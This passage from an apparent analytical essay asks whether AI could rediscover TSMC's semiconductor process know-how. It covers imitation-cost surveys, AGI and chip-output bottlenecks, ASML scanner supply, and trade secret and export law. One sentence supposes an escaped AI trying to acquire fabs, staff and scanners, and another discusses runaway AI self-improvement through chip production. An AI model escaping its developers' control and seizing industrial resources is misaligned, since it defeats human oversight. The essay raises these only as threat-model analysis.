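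Those averages may understate how much an imitator saves on acquiring know-how, because Mansfield included the factory, its equipment and the start of production in the cost of imitation. Suppose these made up half of the innovator's spending and the imitator had to spend the same amount on them. If the imitator's total was 65% of the innovator's, it spent only 30% as much as the innovator on everything else ((0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5).

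For about one product in seven, though, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's superior know-how, built up through long experience with related products and processes. He says that patents do not reveal this know-how and that imitators cannot easily get it "at least for a period of time". Wang makes a similar claim about chips, but Mansfield treats the difficulty as temporary.

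The 1981 study covered products, but the know-how in a fab concerns processes. The survey by Levin and colleagues is more useful because they asked separately how long a competitor would need to duplicate a new process well enough to significantly affect the market. Chipmakers keep much of what they know out of patents, so the answers for unpatented processes are the most relevant. The table shows how many lines of business had a median answer in each range.

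| Time to duplicate | Major unpatented process | Typical unpatented process |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 22 | 74 |
| 1 to 3 years | 84 | 47 |
| 3 to 5 years | 17 | 6 |
| More than 5 years | 2 | 1 |
| Not possible in time to matter | 4 | 1 |

In 106 of the 129 lines, then, the executives expected a rival to match even a major process within three years, and in only four did they think timely duplication was impossible. But their most common estimate of the cost of duplicating a major unpatented process was 51 to 75% of the innovator's research cost, closely followed by 76 to 100%.

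The executives also rated ways of learning about a rival's new process. They rated independent research highest, at 4.76 out of 7, followed by licensing at 4.58. Reverse engineering and publications both scored 4.07, hiring the rival's research staff 4.02, and talking to its employees 3.64. They therefore considered redoing the work more effective than getting the answer from someone who already had it. This is hard to reconcile with Collins's study of laser builders, none of whom succeeded without personal contact. One possible reason is that the executives were describing companies already working in the same field.

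The executives scored lead time at 5.11 and moving quickly down the learning curve at 5.02 as ways to protect the advantage from a new process, compared with 4.31 for secrecy. Levin and colleagues note that earlier studies of the semiconductor industry had reached the same conclusion about lead time and learning. This fits TSMC quite well. If a rival needs two or three years to match each node, and TSMC brings out a new one every two or three years, the rival will always be about one node behind, even though it eventually rediscovers everything. A state that only wanted a supply of capable chips could accept being a node behind.

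These surveys have weaknesses as a guide to modern fabs. They are around 40 years old, and the executives in Levin's survey gave opinions, which varied a good deal even within one industry. The surveys also covered one innovation at a time. A modern node contains hundreds of interdependent process changes, so a newcomer would have to duplicate all of them and then make them work together. If several teams could work in parallel, duplicating all the changes might not take much longer than duplicating the slowest one, but integration would have to wait until most of them were ready.

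### AI as a supply of expert labour

If rediscovery takes many skilled people several years, a large supply of artificial experts should speed it up. The best-known version of this idea comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could cause very rapid growth in physical production as well as in software. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

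One premise of this view is that developers can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system in parallel as soon as they have trained it. No chipmaker could hire that many people. A million copies spread over a process of 5,000 steps would give each step 200 full-time specialists, who could read every relevant paper and patent and examine every measurement from every wafer.

Davidson and Hadshar expect human workers to remain necessary at first, with AI systems directing them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that the AI could give each worker specific advice and look for improvements across the whole factory. They estimate that this stage could increase physical output about tenfold. This figure is the product of three rough factors, which are about 2 for more productive workers, about 3 for better-run organisations and about 2 for people who move from desk jobs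 to manual work.

The factor of 3 is the most relevant to chipmaking. It comes from studies of how much productivity varies between firms, and it rests on the assumption that AI could bring an average firm up to the level of the best by improving its planning and organisation. AI might remove much of TSMC's advantage over its rivals if that advantage comes mainly from better planning and organisation, but better management would not be enough if it comes from experience that only TSMC has. Davidson and Hadshar do not discuss chipmaking process know-how or trade secrets in their note.

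They don't say so, but their cameras and microphones could still help with unwritten practice. If everyone on a shift runs dummy wafers after cleaning a chamber, a recording would show it even if nobody had written it down. But this would only work in a fab where people already knew the trick, because a new fab would have nothing to record until somebody discovered it.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build, and that physical output could then double roughly every year. Robot arms may be that straightforward to build, but an EUV scanner is much harder.

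More labour also does not make a wafer move through the fab faster. Suppose half the time needed to duplicate a process goes on analysis and planning, and the other half on running experiments. Even if AI eliminated the first half, a duplication that used to take one to three years would still take 6 to 18 months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some technologies may not speed up until later because they are "bottlenecked by physical infrastructure for running experiments".

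Defenders of rediscovery can reply that this arithmetic is too pessimistic, because better analysis should reduce the number of experiments. An engineer who understands why a run failed needs fewer runs to fix it. This seems right in principle, and AI-guided process experiments can measure the size of the reduction. The number of AI copies is a poor guide to it, since the two-hundredth specialist on an etching step may have nothing to add to what the first twenty worked out.

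### Newcomers without a fab

The main objection to all of this evidence is that the companies that rediscovered the know-how were already experienced. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had been making chips for decades before they made a FinFET. Mansfield and his colleagues drew their sample from major firms, and Levin and colleagues surveyed only publicly traded companies, which they admit left out many start-ups. Such companies already had factories, suppliers and trained staff before they tried to match a rival.

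Economists call the ability to use other people's technology "absorptive capacity", and companies build it partly by doing their own research. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, another of Mansfield's studies, shows how valuable it can be. Japanese firms developed new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but only when they started from technology that came from outside the firm. They had also invested heavily in the means to use such technology, spending a larger share of their money than American firms did on tooling and manufacturing facilities.

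The usual answer is that whoever operates the AI could buy or hire what the AI lacks. GlobalFoundries, for example, stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018 but still has working fabs and experienced engineers. A rich enough buyer could in principle acquire a company like that, add new machines and put a capable AI in charge of process development. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC and CXMT have recruited engineers from foreign rivals to learn faster.

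This answer partly concedes the tacit-knowledge view, because an operator who hires experienced engineers is buying tacit knowledge, and the AI would no longer be rediscovering everything from the physics. But the engineers would not need to come from TSMC. People who had run an older process could teach the AI how chambers drift and how to trace a defect, and it could work out the rest of a newer process by experiment.

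The remaining dispute is about time and access. The objection hardly applies to Intel and Samsung, which already have fabs, staff and scanners. A government or an escaped AI would first have to obtain all three, then keep the people involved cooperating for the years the work would take.

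## The view that machines and time bind before knowledge does

On this view, chip output would grow slowly even if a capable AI had all of TSMC's written recipes and the tacit knowledge of every engineer who works there. The AI would still have to wait for ASML to build scanners, for contractors to build a fab and for wafers to pass through it.

### An estimate from inside a fab

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has argued for this view in detail by estimating how chip production would change if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI) tomorrow. He defines AGI as AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, including the desk work at ASML and at construction firms. He estimates that annual growth in advanced chips (7 nm and below) would rise from 14%, a projection by the trade association SEMI, to between 16.8% and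 18.2%. For chips of all kinds, he estimates that it would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

Both ranges are the baseline rate multiplied by 1.2 to 1.3, and he applies them to the first two or three years. Growth that is 20 to 30% faster adds less than 20 to 30% to output over that time. At 14% a year, output is 48% higher after three years. At his faster rates it is 59 to 65% higher, so AGI would have added about 8 to 11% to the number of chips made in the third year.

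He says the 20 to 30% is a guess. He is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, which draws on more than three years of building AI for fabs, but much less confident about what AGI could do. He also expects some of his timelines to be wrong, because companies keep the relevant data private.

His pessimism is not about engineering. He thinks AGI might do the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster, so that it would no longer hold anything up. What remains is physical:

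- **Scanners.** ASML needs four or five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. It depends on specialised suppliers, whose work includes slow jobs such as grinding optics.
- **Yield.** Nobody can fully predict how thousands of steps interact. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the signal that an AI would need. Leading-edge fabs have historically spent one or two years on this work.
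- **Waiting.** Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow faults show up.
- **Construction.** Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, of which better scheduling might save three to six.

The engineer also lists breakthroughs that would change his mind, though he sees no plausible route to any of them. He would reconsider if engineers could predict yield by simulation, without running wafers, if ASML went from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years, or if a new method could print fine patterns without EUV light. He would also reconsider if AI found a way to harden concrete in hours, or if another industry, such as aerospace or drugs, had already used automation to eliminate repeated physical trials.

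He asks because he worries about runaway AI progress, in which AI systems help make more chips, which then run more and better AI. He thinks chip production is too slow for this loop to happen suddenly, but he accepts that AI might still improve quickly through better software on existing chips.

### How many scanners ASML makes

The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV scanners a quarter in some passages and about 65 a year in others. The annual figure is correct. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at around 65 "low NA" EUV systems, the standard type. Chipmakers are only beginning to use the newer High-NA type in production. Its optics collect light over a wider angle, so it can print finer patterns. ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), which is consistent with the annual figure.

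| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped, according to Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | About 65 | ASML's target |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned, 30% above 2026 |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under study, a further 30% |

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that even with these increases, supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. The company is considering adding perhaps a dozen scanners to the 2028 figure, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). That would bring the total to about 122, far below the 200 that would change the engineer's mind.

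A buyer also has to wait for the machines. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) gives a typical lead time of 18 months to two years for chipmaking equipment, somewhat longer than the engineer's 12 to 18 months. ASML is holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030 because its finance chief, Roger Dassen, does not want to sell out before some customers have had a chance to order.

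The shortage does not affect everyone equally. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion, although that was before Fouquet's warning. A Korean industry official told The Korea Times that it was hard to call the current situation a bottleneck, but that one could develop if demand stayed this strong.

When ASML does increase scanner production, chip output responds slowly because the new machines join a large existing fleet. Suppose chipmakers had 300 EUV scanners. If ASML delivered 85 more in a year instead of 65, its output would be about 30% higher, but the fleet would be only about 5% larger, at 385 scanners instead of 365.

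### How long a fab takes

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build. In January 2026 remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he said the company's spending that year would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the main increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Samsung has a similar schedule for its first fab at Yongin, South Korea, where it plans to break ground in October 2026 and start operations in 2029.

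Less of this time is physically necessary than the engineer's argument suggests. His range runs from 18 months in Taiwan to 38 in the United States. Concrete takes as long to harden in both places, so most of the 20-month difference presumably comes from permits, the supply of experienced builders and how contractors organise the work. An AI that was good at planning might recover more of that difference than the three to six months he allows, though it would still depend on the authorities for permits.

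Financial caution also slows growth. TSMC's capital spending rose sharply in 2021, stayed roughly flat afterwards and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips was growing rapidly. Stratechery blames today's shortage on that restraint, which it considers rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come before it sells any wafers, so a fab without customers loses money heavily, and Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. If this is right, part of the slow growth in the engineer's baseline comes from a business decision. A government, or an AI developer sure of its own demand, could pay for fabs that TSMC would not risk building.

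The engineer's estimate also covers only two or three years, so a fab begun on the day AGI arrived would open at about the time the estimate ends. His low figure therefore follows largely from construction times, and most objections to it concern either existing fabs or later years.

### More chips from the same machines

An existing fab can produce more working chips without new scanners if fewer chips fail. Raising yield from 70% to 77% gives 10% more working chips from the same wafers, which is about the total gain the engineer expects from AGI after three years. He works on yield and names it as one of the areas where AGI would help most, but he does not calculate the gain from improving it.

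A mature process that already yields 90% can produce at most 11% more working chips, but large AI chips have more room for improvement. By the formula used earlier, halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre would raise the yield of an 8 cm² chip from 45% to 67%, which is about 50% more working chips. Spare circuits would make the real gain smaller, and a fab can make this gain only once, because yield cannot exceed 100%.

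Upgrades can also make installed scanners faster, and ASML describes them as the easiest and fastest way for customers to get more output. Many are mainly software, according to ASML's July 2026 results interview, so the scanner loses little working time. An upgrade that let each of 300 scanners process 10% more wafers would add as much capacity as 30 new machines, or nearly half of ASML's production for 2026. A capable AI could write such software, although engineers would have to test it on real scanners.

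New scanner models are also faster. One generation raised the rate from 160 wafers an hour to 220, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and Tom's Hardware reports that a model due in early 2027 will process 260. Dassen said in July that the 30% increase in scanners planned for 2027 would therefore add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries did. Tom's Hardware cautions that the benefit to a fab depends on its other equipment. If the etching machines are already fully occupied, faster printing only lengthens the queue for them.

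Wei said TSMC would rely on this kind of productivity gain in 2026 and 2027, until the new fabs open. A capable AI working for TSMC could therefore probably beat the engineer's estimate in the first few years, though not by a large multiple.

### Faster machine makers and robots

ASML's recent record is a reason to doubt that its output is close to a physical limit. Its forecast for 2026 deliveries of EUV scanners rose from "at least 60" in April to about 65 in July. If the figure for 2025 is right, that would be an increase of almost half in one year, in response to orders and without anything like AGI. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fouquet says the company can reach as many as 110 a year in its existing clean rooms by using the space better.

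ASML could build more machines in its existing space by assembling each one faster. If each scanner occupies a bay for five months, cutting that to four would let the same bays produce 25% more machines. ASML is already trying to shorten assembly, and an AI that could study every delay and reschedule every part might help it go further. Suppliers would have to keep up, but Fouquet says that they, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not the limiting factor at present. Once the existing space is full, ASML will need new buildings, and it does not expect the first phase of its Eindhoven expansion to open before 2029.

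Robots could ease some of the remaining limits. The engineer thinks ordinary human research is extremely unlikely to produce humanoid robots within ten years, based largely on his robotics professor's opinions. This is weak evidence about how soon they would arrive in a world with AGI, which would presumably work on robotics too.

He argues more convincingly that robots would make little difference inside a fab. Machines already move and process the wafers, and people mostly maintain and repair the equipment. Robots that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test them for months before trusting them. Human technicians are also fairly quick to train. Entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes two years.

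This reasoning applies less well to work outside the fab. Robots that could build clean rooms, machine precision parts and assemble scanners would ease the shortages he considers most important. But they would first have to exist in large numbers, and the factories they built would still be years from producing chips. Their early arrival would therefore undermine a ten-year version of his forecast more than the two-to-three-year one.

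### Who can make chips, and how many

The engineer's argument is mainly about how many chips the world makes, which is a separate question from who is able to make them. Even if ASML's deliveries fixed the total number of wafers, what each buyer could do with its share would depend on its know-how.

In a rough calculation, a scanner that prints 230 wafers an hour without stopping makes about 165,000 exposures a month. At 30 to 35 exposures per wafer, as on the 3 nm node, that is enough for about 5,000 finished wafers. With the two defect densities used earlier for large AI chips, the same scanner would produce roughly 155,000 working chips under the better process and roughly 6,000 under the worse one. Real fabs would differ by less, but the total number of working chips still depends on who receives the machines.

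Know-how therefore matters more under this view than it first appears to. While the number of scanners is fixed, raising yield is one of the few ways to get more chips, and that takes know-how. A fab with poor know-how may make far fewer chips than its machines allow.

A capable AI would soon run into that ceiling at TSMC, which already has the know-how. Better knowledge would let Intel and Samsung make more chips with the scanners they have already paid for, but they would still have to persuade customers to switch. Stratechery notes that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, which makes a large customer reluctant to leave TSMC for a process that may turn out worse.

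A newcomer that had the AI and the money but no place in ASML's queue would be worse off. Elon Musk's proposed TeraFab, which has yet to produce a chip, would compete for scanners with TSMC, Samsung and the large memory makers. ASML now demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, and is assessing how ready customers are before it takes orders for 2029 and 2030. A newcomer that could not show it had a building and a working process might struggle to get a place.

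China cannot buy EUV scanners, so TSMC's EUV recipes would be of limited use there unless China's own prototype scanner became a production machine. Other know-how, such as how to trace a defect or keep an etching chamber stable, does not depend on EUV and would immediately help Chinese fabs make chips with the older scanners they already own.

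## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

A rival that worked out TSMC's process in its own fab would not break trade secret law, even if it arrived at exactly the same recipes, because that law restricts how people obtain other people's secrets, not independent discovery. But a patent can stop engineers from using a process they invented independently, and export controls can stop them from sharing it.

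### Improper means

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue anyone who acquires a trade secret by "improper means". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper, but excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition".

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) takes the same approach. Article 3 permits "independent discovery or creation" and lets people study, take apart and test a publicly available product. They may do the same with a product they hold privately, such as a prototype, unless a contract or another valid duty forbids it.

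Taiwan's law matters most for TSMC. The English text of Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (2020), from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, prohibits only "theft, fraud, coercion, bribery, unauthorized reproduction", breaches of secrecy, inducing others to commit them, and "any other similar means". It doesn't mention independent discovery or reverse engineering, but running experiments or examining a purchased chip does not resemble anything on that list.

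The three laws differ more in how they define a secret and how they treat people who receive a stolen one. The EU definition below follows the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

| | United States | European Union | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information is secret if it is | not generally known or "readily ascertainable" by proper means | not generally known or "readily accessible" to people in the field | not known to people who generally deal with such information |
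| Someone who receives a stolen secret is liable if they | knew or had reason to know | knew or ought to have known | knew, or failed to know through gross negligence |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government | Left to member states | 5 years, or 10 if the secret is for use abroad |

"Improper" can include conduct that breaks no other law. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), an American appeals court ruled against two photographers who had photographed a half-built chemical plant from the air. An expert might have deduced DuPont's secret process from the pictures. The photographers had not trespassed, but the court thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to put a roof over a construction site. A court could rule similarly against the operator of an AI system that inferred the layout of an unfinished fab from drone pictures.

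### Why the law leaves room for rediscovery

The US Supreme Court explained the reasons in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), which WIPO reproduces. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a crystal 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Several employees later left and founded or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970.

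Bicron took about eight months to reach a point that had taken Harshaw 17 years. The trial court found that the former Harshaw employees had used Harshaw's secrets, and it ordered them to stop using 20 of the 40 that Harshaw claimed. The eight months therefore don't show how long rediscovery takes, but the difference suggests that Harshaw had spent most of its time developing know-how rather than equipment.

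The Supreme Court had to decide whether Ohio could protect such secrets at all. Federal patent law offers inventors a temporary monopoly if they publish their inventions, and a state law that gave them the same monopoly without publication would undermine that bargain. Chief Justice Burger concluded that Ohio's law was too weak to do so. He wrote that a patent is a "barrier" against everyone, while trade secret law works "relatively as a sieve", because rivals can still discover the secret honestly. Few inventors who could get a patent would choose trade secret protection instead. He added that a state law strong enough to draw many of them away from patents would be invalid.

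Congress and the states deliberately left people free to rediscover a secret. If a state banned independent discovery, the owner of a secret would have a monopoly that never expired and would never have to publish anything in return.

Burger also doubted that secrecy holds back progress for long. He cited research on multiple discovery, the common pattern in which several people make the same discovery at about the same time. He thought others would probably soon find whatever one inventor kept hidden, and he noted that once a secret invention is in use, competitors know the problem has a solution.

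Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. He thought some inventors would prefer secrecy, because a secret can last forever and a patent then lasted 17 years. TSMC's records give his view some support, since the company has registered several times as many trade secrets as it has filed patent applications. But many of those secrets may be too minor to patent, and Burger saw no harm in keeping such things secret.

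Congress made a similar choice about chip layouts in 1984. A mask work is the pattern of the layers that make up a chip, and American law protects its owner against copying for ten years. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights* still lets a competitor reproduce the pattern to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it, then use what it learns in its own original layout. Engineers can therefore photograph a rival's chip layer by layer. The exception is of limited use to someone who wants TSMC's process, because the layouts mostly belong to customers such as Nvidia and the protection never covered manufacturing methods.

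The general rule on reverse engineering applies to manufacturing methods. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, describes the practice as "uniformly accepted", even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product.

### When independent discovery is no defence

A patent applies even to people who don't know about it. If TSMC holds a patent on a way of forming the insulating cap over a transistor's gate, a rival whose AI invents the same method must get a licence, find another method or wait for the patent to expire. American law also lets the owner of a patented process take legal action against imported products made with that process.

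Patents have two weaknesses for TSMC. They apply country by country, so an American patent does not stop a fab in China from using the process for chips sold there. Competitors can also learn from them what to avoid. An AI system could read all of TSMC's published applications and look for a way around each claim. The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues already considered such workarounds the main limit on process patents.

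A rival might try to patent a process that TSMC uses in secret, because the process is not yet public. TSMC could often keep using it under exceptions for earlier users, although these vary between countries. The rival would also need a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor, so a process that an AI found without a significant human contribution would not qualify for a patent.

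### Rules on where technology may go

Export controls depend on what the technology is and who will receive it, not on how the exporter learned it. If an AI developer in California rediscovered a 3 nm process entirely through its own experiments, it would own the knowledge but would still need a US government licence to send the controlled details to a Chinese chipmaker. It could need one even to show them to a Chinese employee in California, because American rules treat that as an export. Rules introduced in October 2022 also restrict Americans from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips, whatever the source of their expertise. Publishing the details would generally take them outside the controls on technology, but would give away their commercial value.

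Such rules do not stop a Chinese company from rediscovering the process in China. They matter more if the most capable AI systems belong to American companies, because the rules might prevent those companies from using the systems for Chinese fabs.

Taiwan has special rules for its most valuable secrets. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to cover what it calls national core key technologies. Chang's *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection* describes the amendment as a landmark change. Penalties reach 12 years in prison, and Taiwanese courts have used the Act to convict people over TSMC's 2 nm secrets. The government announced the first 22 technologies, including semiconductors, in December 2023 (Mao, Yu and Tien, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). Some researchers on government-funded projects in these fields must get approval before entering mainland China, and this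 requirement can continue for three years after the work ends.

Taiwan also wants TSMC's newest nodes to stay on the island, but officials have given conflicting accounts of the rule. According to TechSpot, lawmakers amended the Industrial Innovation Act to add an "N-1" rule, which lets a company use abroad only technology at least one generation behind its best in Taiwan. In *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, Tom's Hardware expected the change to take effect by the end of 2025. Taiwan News reports that a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council described a stricter "N-2" rule to lawmakers, with a gap of two generations. Tom's Hardware estimates that this gap could keep overseas fabs two or even four years behind, depending on how one counts generations.

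The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, gave a different account in February 2026. 聯合新聞網's *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米* reports him saying that the required gap applies only to investment in China. Elsewhere a gap arises anyway, because TSMC develops each process in Taiwan and moves it abroad only after successful volume production. He told 廖 and 鍾, in *經長︰3大優先留台 半導體不會空洞化*, that there was no need to enforce this by regulation. But another 聯合新聞網 report, *台積日本廠直攻3奈米*, has him adding that, in practice, officials also ask for a gap in other countries.

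TSMC's plan to make 3 nm chips at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, does not settle which version is right, because it fits the N-1 rule now that 2 nm chips are in production in Taiwan and could fit N-2 by the time the fab opens. The safest reading is that Taiwan has a firm policy for countries outside China but perhaps no gap fixed by law.

The government can enforce that policy through its power to approve investments. It approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's American subsidiary in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). Two weeks later, TSMC pledged another $100 billion for the United States, and the government promised to work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Whatever its exact form, the rule limits what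 TSMC may take abroad and how many engineers outside Taiwan get to work with the newest process. It does not restrict Intel's own research.

Taiwan is also preparing tighter export rules for AI hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* cites an interview in which Kung said unauthorised shipments of advanced chips and AI servers to China would become a crime. He gave no date, and the plan covers finished goods rather than know-how.

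### Hiring the people who know

Engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs, so employers use non-compete clauses to stop them from joining a rival for a time. In Taiwan, such a clause can last no more than two years after the engineer leaves, and the employer must pay reasonable compensation for it. California, where many chip designers and AI companies are based, does not enforce such clauses against employees.

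TSMC introduces a new node about every two years, so under a clause of that length, an engineer's knowledge of the newest recipes could be outdated by the time a rival can use it. Broader skills, such as tracing a defect through a thousand steps, would lose much less of their value. A newcomer with a capable AI might want those skills most, because the AI could search for the recipes.

After the clause expires, the former employee must still keep the old employer's secrets but may use ordinary professional skill. According to the European Parliament's summary, nothing in the EU directive permits limits on "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course" of employment. Much tacit knowledge therefore moves legally when people change jobs. American law protects intangible information as well as documents, so an unwritten trick can in principle be a trade secret. But the owner has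 to tell a court what the secret is, which is hard when it is a judgement that nobody has put into words.

### How an import ban threatened BOE

Courts in Taiwan or the United States cannot easily close a factory in another country, but the US International Trade Commission (ITC) can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets, wherever the theft took place. In 2023 Samsung Display brought such a case against BOE, a Chinese screen maker, over secrets for manufacturing OLED screens rather than processors.

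A judge at the U.S. International Trade Commission found in July 2025 that BOE had misappropriated secrets in four of the five categories at issue. He recommended a ban of 14 years and 8 months, according to the Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Review in Part* (2025). The full Commission let the finding of misappropriation stand but decided to review other points, including whether Samsung had an American industry that BOE could harm.

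Samsung Display and BOE settled in November 2025, and no ban took effect. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026) records that the commission closed the case without taking a position on the points under review. Counterpoint Research's *SDC, BOE Reach Settlement Following ITC's Preliminary Ruling* (2025) attributes the settlement, which ended the companies' lawsuits worldwide, to the threat of a long exclusion from the American market.

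The Commission usually bases the length of such a ban on how long the infringer would have needed to develop the secrets independently. If the judge followed that practice, he thought the secrets had saved BOE almost 15 years of work. A company with a capable AI could ask for a two-year ban if it could show that the AI would have found the same secrets in two years. The penalty for stealing would therefore fall as independent discovery became easier.

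Samsung's separate patent case against BOE shows how much the requirement of an American industry matters. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of the Commission's Final Determination Finding No Violation of Section 337* (2025) closed the case without finding a violation of the import law, although the Commission found that BOE had infringed three Samsung patents. The Korea Times' *Samsung Display wins OLED patent suit over BOE* (2025) presents the infringement finding as a victory. OLED-Info's *The ITC finds that BOE infringes upon SDC's AMOLED patents* explains that the Commission saw no effect on an American display industry. TSMC would probably meet this requirement more easily because it already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

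### Is a secret still secret if an AI can find it?

These statutes do not mention AI, and the courts have not settled how they apply to it. The most obvious problem is that the American definition of a trade secret excludes information that competitors can readily ascertain by proper means. Courts generally consider how much time, effort and money competitors would need to do so. Kanarik and colleagues put the cost of searching for one recipe at over $100,000. If AI cut that to $5,000 and a few days, a defendant could argue that the recipe was no longer a trade secret.

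If a recipe is not a trade secret, that helps thieves as well as honest researchers. Someone who steals it does not misappropriate a trade secret, though they may still be guilty of hacking or liable for breach of contract.

The argument is much weaker for a whole process. Finding 1,000 recipes would cost $5 million even at $5,000 each, and the company would still have to make them work together. The EU definition covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of information, so a combination can be secret even if the parts are not. An American appeals court took a similar view in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Anyone could look up an insurance quote on Compulife's public website, but the court held that using a bot to collect millions of them could be misappropriation.

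Whether TSMC's recipes are readily ascertainable would also depend on who has the AI. If only one developer had a system that could find them, they would hardly be so for competitors in general, but they might be if every chipmaker could rent one. Taiwan's Act avoids some of this difficulty because its test is whether people in the field know the information, not how easily they could find it. A recipe known only to TSMC could therefore remain a secret in Taiwan after losing that status in the United States.

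### Leaked documents in the training data

Suppose an engineer steals TSMC recipes and posts them on an obscure website, and an AI developer's software collects them along with billions of other pages. The engineer is liable, but the developer's liability depends on what it knew or should have known, and when.

A developer that bought the files from a hacker would have little defence. One that collected them by accident might not be liable at first. But if TSMC told it about the theft and it kept offering a model that could reproduce the recipes, it would be using or disclosing secrets it knew were stolen. American law makes some allowance for people who acquire a secret by accident and change their position before they find out, for instance by spending a lot of money on it. A developer might argue that an expensive training run qualifies. That argument looks weak, because the allowance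 appears in the clause on accident or mistake, and the separate clause on secrets that come from a thief has no such exception.

A chipmaker that only rents the model is less directly involved in the theft. It may have no reason to suspect a recipe until TSMC complains, although its engineers ought to be suspicious if a suggestion includes TSMC's internal machine names.

The leak might also end the recipes' protection as trade secrets. If most of the industry learned them, later users would be free to use them, and TSMC would have claims only against the people who leaked them. Poor security can weaken TSMC's position even before that. The Legal 500's *How to Protect Trade Secrets from the Perspective of Labour Law* mentions Taiwanese rulings that refused protection because a company had failed to restrict access to its information.

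It is also unclear what a court could order the developer to do. Taiwan's Act lets a trade secret's owner request the destruction of products of the misappropriation and of items used exclusively for it. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so it might not count as an item used exclusively for misappropriation, and whether it is a product of misappropriation is debatable. Filters that block the recipes would be a milder remedy, but TSMC would have to trust that they worked.

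### Proving that a discovery was independent

The BOE case shows that a company claiming independent discovery needs evidence. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Issuance of Initial Determination on Violation of Section 337* (2025) records that BOE failed to prove that it had developed the secrets itself or could have derived them from public sources. The judge also sanctioned BOE for destroying evidence, though the Commission was still reviewing the sanctions when the case ended.

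An AI developer could keep better records than most human laboratories. It could save every prompt, proposed recipe and measurement, and show how the settings changed from one experiment to the next. It could also give a fresh copy of the system the same data and see whether the copy reached a similar answer.

The weak point is the model's training before the project began. No one has read all of the text used to train a large model, and a model's explanation of where an idea came from is not reliable evidence. A developer would need to keep a copy of the training data and search it for TSMC material. A model trained only on data the developer had checked would be easier to defend but might be less capable.

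An identical recipe is stronger evidence of copying if many different recipes would have worked. Suppose a court begins with a 10% suspicion that a company copied, and a copied recipe would certainly match. If independent researchers would reach the same settings only once in 100 attempts, the match raises the probability of copying to about 92%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

If physics leaves so little choice that half of all independent attempts would end at those settings, the probability rises to only 18%:

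0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The figures are invented, but the parties would argue over this point. A company that matched TSMC on hundreds of recipes would find it very hard to argue that the matches were a coincidence, particularly if they included arbitrary choices or mistakes.

### One etch recipe from four sources

Suppose a chipmaker's AI proposes a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole, and every setting matches TSMC's secret recipe. The chipmaker's liability depends on where the AI's recipe came from.

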